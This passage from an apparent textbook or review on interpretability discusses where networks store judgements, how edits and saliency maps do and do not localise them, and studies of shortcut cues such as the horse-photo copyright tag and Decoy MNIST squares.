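One explanation for the mismatch is that an intervention can use a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a dormant parallel pathway and connect it to rank-one edits of facts. For example, suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for one city and 0 for another, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Neither one carries information about the city to the output. An experimenter takes the component of $(1,0)$ along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, which is $(0.5,0.5)$, and adds it to the other city's activations, $(0,0)$. The second activation becomes 0.5, and the output changes as if the network had been using this direction to tell the cities apart.

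Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well a successful edit supports a claim about location. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. An earlier study had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this edit and compared it with edits to 16 random sets of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked far better, which looked like good evidence that those heads hold the concept of truthfulness.

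However, the fixed vector was a rather poor edit. Wang and Veitch replaced it with an edit trained to make true answers more likely than false ones, still changing the network only at the selected heads. With this edit, the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but so did random sets of 16. They then tried 24 single heads at random and found five that did just as well on their own. None of these five had distinguished true from false answers particularly well.

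The comparison with random locations is valuable because, without it, the success at the chosen heads would have been persuasive. An optimised edit adds information from the examples used to optimise it, and many parts of a network can pass that information on. Sufficiency is therefore the weakest of the three tests. However, the chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model only had to rate fixed answers, so they may have some special role that the main measure misses.

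Evaluating such methods properly would require knowing the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that another attribution method can't provide this, because comparing the two would only measure how well they agree. For language models, it instead chooses which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data, then checks whether methods for removing knowledge find them. This approach is similar to the image-specific channels of Maini and colleagues and could be adapted to image classifiers.

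### What it can mean to say where a judgement is stored

"Where" has at least three meanings in these experiments. It can mean the weights in which training left the information, which researchers test by resetting and retraining a layer. It can also mean the part of the network that carries the information while it processes an input, as in causal tracing, or the place where an edit changes the judgement with the fewest side effects. In the husky and wolf classifier, training left the rule in the last layer, but the information about snow passes through the layers below, and an edit could work in either place.

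If a network stores copies of a judgement in several places, removing one copy won't remove the judgement. So if an experimenter removes one part of the network and finds no change, that doesn't show whether the part held a copy. The experimenter would have to remove all the copies together, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly. For example, a layer of 512 units has more than 130,000 pairs and 22 million triples.

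A judgement can also have a definite place in the network without having a unit of its own. Suppose two activations stand for snow, $s$, and trees, $t$. An equivalent network could hold the mixtures

$$u=\frac{s+t}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}$$

and separate them again with the weights of the next layer. For an image with $s=4$ and $t=0$, deleting $u$ would leave a snow value of 2 and produce a tree value of −2. Neither unit is the snow unit, but an editor can still remove snow cleanly by changing the weights that leave both of them together. *Network Dissection* (2017) found the same thing in real image classifiers. Rotating a layer's activations in this way destroyed the match between units and concepts without making the activations any less useful for telling images apart.

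The third sense is the one that matters to someone who wants to correct a network, and it is meaningful only relative to a particular kind of edit. A useful claim would specify the weights, the change to them, and the images on which the judgement should and shouldn't change. It would also include a comparison with equally large changes elsewhere in the network. If changes in several places work equally well, the owner can use any of them, but has no grounds for saying that the judgement is stored in one of those places rather than another.

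There may also be no set of weights that can be changed without side effects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared language models using the same data and the same methods for removing knowledge. With all three methods, models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. If image classifiers behave the same way, the side effects of removing the rule about snow depend partly on how the network was trained, and no method for finding weights can prevent them in a network that has thoroughly mixed that rule with others.

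## What a saliency map can contribute to correcting a network

A saliency map can help people notice that the snow classifier relies on snow, which they must do before they can choose which weights to change. On Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks, both the plain input gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object. A faithful map can therefore suggest what needs to change, such as reliance on a background or a watermark, but not where in the network to change it.

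### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which isn't a neural network. It computes statistics of small patches of a photograph and passes them to a separate linear classifier for each kind of object. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

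For one horse photograph, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

A single saliency map, whether it looks odd or normal, is weak evidence of whether a network relies on a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut on some images even when the model uses it consistently. Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this problem by examining many maps together. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, leaving a person only a few groups to inspect. For horses, it found four groups: a horse with its rider,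 hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag in upright photographs, and a tag in wide ones.

The same method also revealed a fault in the convolutional network. The researchers had padded the photographs at the borders to make them square, and the network used the padding, often plain blue, to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

The next step is to check the suspicion by altering images. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The edits are much better evidence than the maps because they show that the tag changes the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

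Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, offer a way to measure such reliance over many images. For a cue that goes with class $j$, their spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}=\Pr\big[\hat y(x+\text{cue})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\ne j\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x$ is an image without the cue. If adding the tag turns 90 out of 100 photographs that the classifier had not called horses into "horse", the score is 0.9. In their experiments, a model counts as reliant on the cue above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1.

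Someone must then choose a correction. They could crop the tag out of the training photographs, or paste it onto photographs of every class, and retrain. They could also edit the weights directly, but they would first need to find candidate weights and test them for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The search is narrower for the Fisher vector classifier because only its linear classifier for "horse" learned from the horse labels. The rule about the tag must therefore lie in that linear classifier's weights, just as the rule about snow lies in the last layer of the husky and wolf classifier.

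In this one design, the map narrows the search a little further. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for eight overlapping areas of the photograph: the whole, three strips and four quarters. The corner with the tag belongs to only three of them, so the relevant weights are mainly those for these three areas. In a convolutional layer, a bright corner in the map doesn't narrow down the weights at all. (The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 does have separate weights for each position, but training need not have put the rule there.)

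The last step is to retest the network, and the benchmark's own test images aren't enough for this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that validation and test images often contain the same misleading cue as the training images, so accuracy stays high even when the network relies on the cue. The retest should include images of horses and of other objects, both with and without the tag. The spurious score isn't enough on its own either, because a classifier that never predicted "horse" would get a perfect score of zero.

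A saliency map can help with the first step in correcting a network, which is forming a suspicion about what is wrong. Checking that suspicion involves altered images, correcting the network depends on the training images or on tests of the weights, and retesting it involves comparing answers.

A saliency map can be more useful if the owner changes the images instead of the weights, for example by covering the corner of every photograph before classifying it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies such interventions, which act on regions of the image while the trained model stays fixed. The weights would still contain the rule about the tag, but the covered tag would no longer trigger it.

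### Training with a penalty on the map

Researchers have also corrected networks by using the saliency map during training, which seems to show that a map can do more than raise a suspicion. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images (180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7, for example) but was random in the test images. An ordinary network with two hidden layers reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but only 55 per cent on the test images. The same design reached 96 per cent on digits without squares.

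To stop the network from using the squares, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\big(A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}},\qquad g_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The array $g$ is a form of input gradient, so it is a saliency map. The mask $A$ is 1 for every pixel the network should ignore, in this case the pixels of the grey square, and 0 elsewhere. With this penalty, test accuracy rose to the level of the network trained on ordinary digits.

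So the method works, and the map is an essential part of it. But training still has to turn the penalty into changes to the weights, and it does this with the penalty's derivative. Since the entries of $A$ are 0 or 1, the derivative for weight $\theta_i$ is

$$2\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\,\frac{\partial g_{nd}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The map supplies $g_{nd}$ and the mask selects the pixels, and both are the same for every weight. Only the last factor, how much the map's value at a pixel would change if this weight changed, differs between weights. The map doesn't contain that factor, so backpropagation has to compute it from the network's weights and activations.

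Networks A, B and C all have the same map, $(3,1)$ for class 1 at $x=(2,1)$. Suppose we penalise the square of the map's first entry, to make class 1 rely less on $x_1$. That entry is $uv$, where $u$ is the weight from $x_1$ to the hidden unit that class 1 uses and $v$ is the weight from that unit to class 1. The penalty is $(uv)^2$, and its derivatives are $2uv^2$ with respect to $u$ and $2u^2v$ with respect to $v$. The table gives the result of one training step of size 0.01 on the penalty alone, with connections of weight zero held fixed.

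| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $u$ | 1 → 0.82 | 3 → 2.94 | 1 → 0.82 |
| Weight $v$ | 3 → 2.94 | 1 → 0.82 | 3 → 2.94 |
| Map entry for $x_1$ | 3 → 2.41 | 3 → 2.41 | 3 → 2.41 |
| Class 2 score | 2 → 1.64 | 2 → 1.96 | 2 → 2 |

The map, the mask and the improvement are identical, but the side effects are not. The step cuts the class 2 score by 18 per cent in A, by 2 per cent in B and not at all in C. In full training, the "right answers" part of the loss would resist the damage to class 2, provided that the training images revealed it. **The map supplies the target, and the derivative of the penalty decides which weights move.**

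Ross and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need a person to draw the mask. They train one network, mark the pixels where its input gradients are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the normal accuracy. In later rounds, some networks went back to using the squares, so a person still has to decide which network relies on the right pixels.

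A network could in principle satisfy the penalty while still using the cue, because a small gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores a pixel, as the one-input example behind integrated gradients showed. Testing on the randomly shaded images therefore gives better evidence of the repair than a map in which the square has gone dark. Ross and colleagues warn against choosing the penalty's strength by validation accuracy when the validation images contain the same cue. They recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal.

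### Can people find faults with saliency maps?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted several faults and looked for signs of them in the maps. One fault came from training a network to tell birds from dogs on images where every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of bamboo. With the animals removed, the network still gave the label matching the background 97 per cent of the time.

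The maps revealed this fault. Maps from 15 saliency methods closely resembled the background part of the network's map for the same scene without the animal, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.78 to 0.98. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a stricter target that marked the whole background and none of the animal, but two SmoothGrad variants scored below 0.1.

Other faults barely changed the maps. The experimenters gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label and compared the maps for these images with those from a network trained on the right labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps were of little use for finding mislabelled images. Re-initialising the upper layers of VGG-16, as a software bug might, again left the maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods nearly unchanged.

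They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. With maps from three saliency methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers said that the background classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. The testers firmly rejected the classifiers trained on wrong labels or with re-initialised weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. People who couldn't recognise the breeds might have relied more on the maps.

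In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on cues that the user doesn't suspect. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. The maps usually highlighted the tag when a test image contained it. But they did not reliably show the cue when it was a blurred background, even to someone who knew what to look for.

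A saliency map can't highlight a cue that is absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a red patch and misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't show the patch because it wasn't in the photograph. The researchers found it by identifying the training image that had most influenced the answer and mapping which of its pixels mattered.

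Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On heatmaps from new networks, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For pictures of the affected class without the cue, its accuracy was 84 to 90 per cent.

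This is good evidence that a hidden cue affects the maps even where the cue is absent. It is less useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a cue, because the additional classifier learned from networks with the same planted cue, and whoever trained those networks had to know what it was.

Maps can also raise false alarms. In the 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues added tags to images and mapped networks that ignored them. For dog breeds, the input gradient maps of such a network had an SSIM of 0.76 with a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.71 for the network that did rely on the tag. Someone who saw only the highlighted tag could not have told which network relied on it, but adding and removing the tag would have shown this. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that how conspicuous a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task, drives explanations.

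Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, some of whom they warned about possible misleading cues. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 out of 5 and the sound one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave the faulty one a 4. The maps made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it, and people who were also warned still gave it a median of 3. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, was warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user.

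More recent work gives no strong reason to revise these findings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, so a poor map may be worse than none. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how well maps explained a decision and how much the maps made them trust it. High ratings wouldn't show that the students could find a fault, and the people in the earlier studies were often too trusting already.
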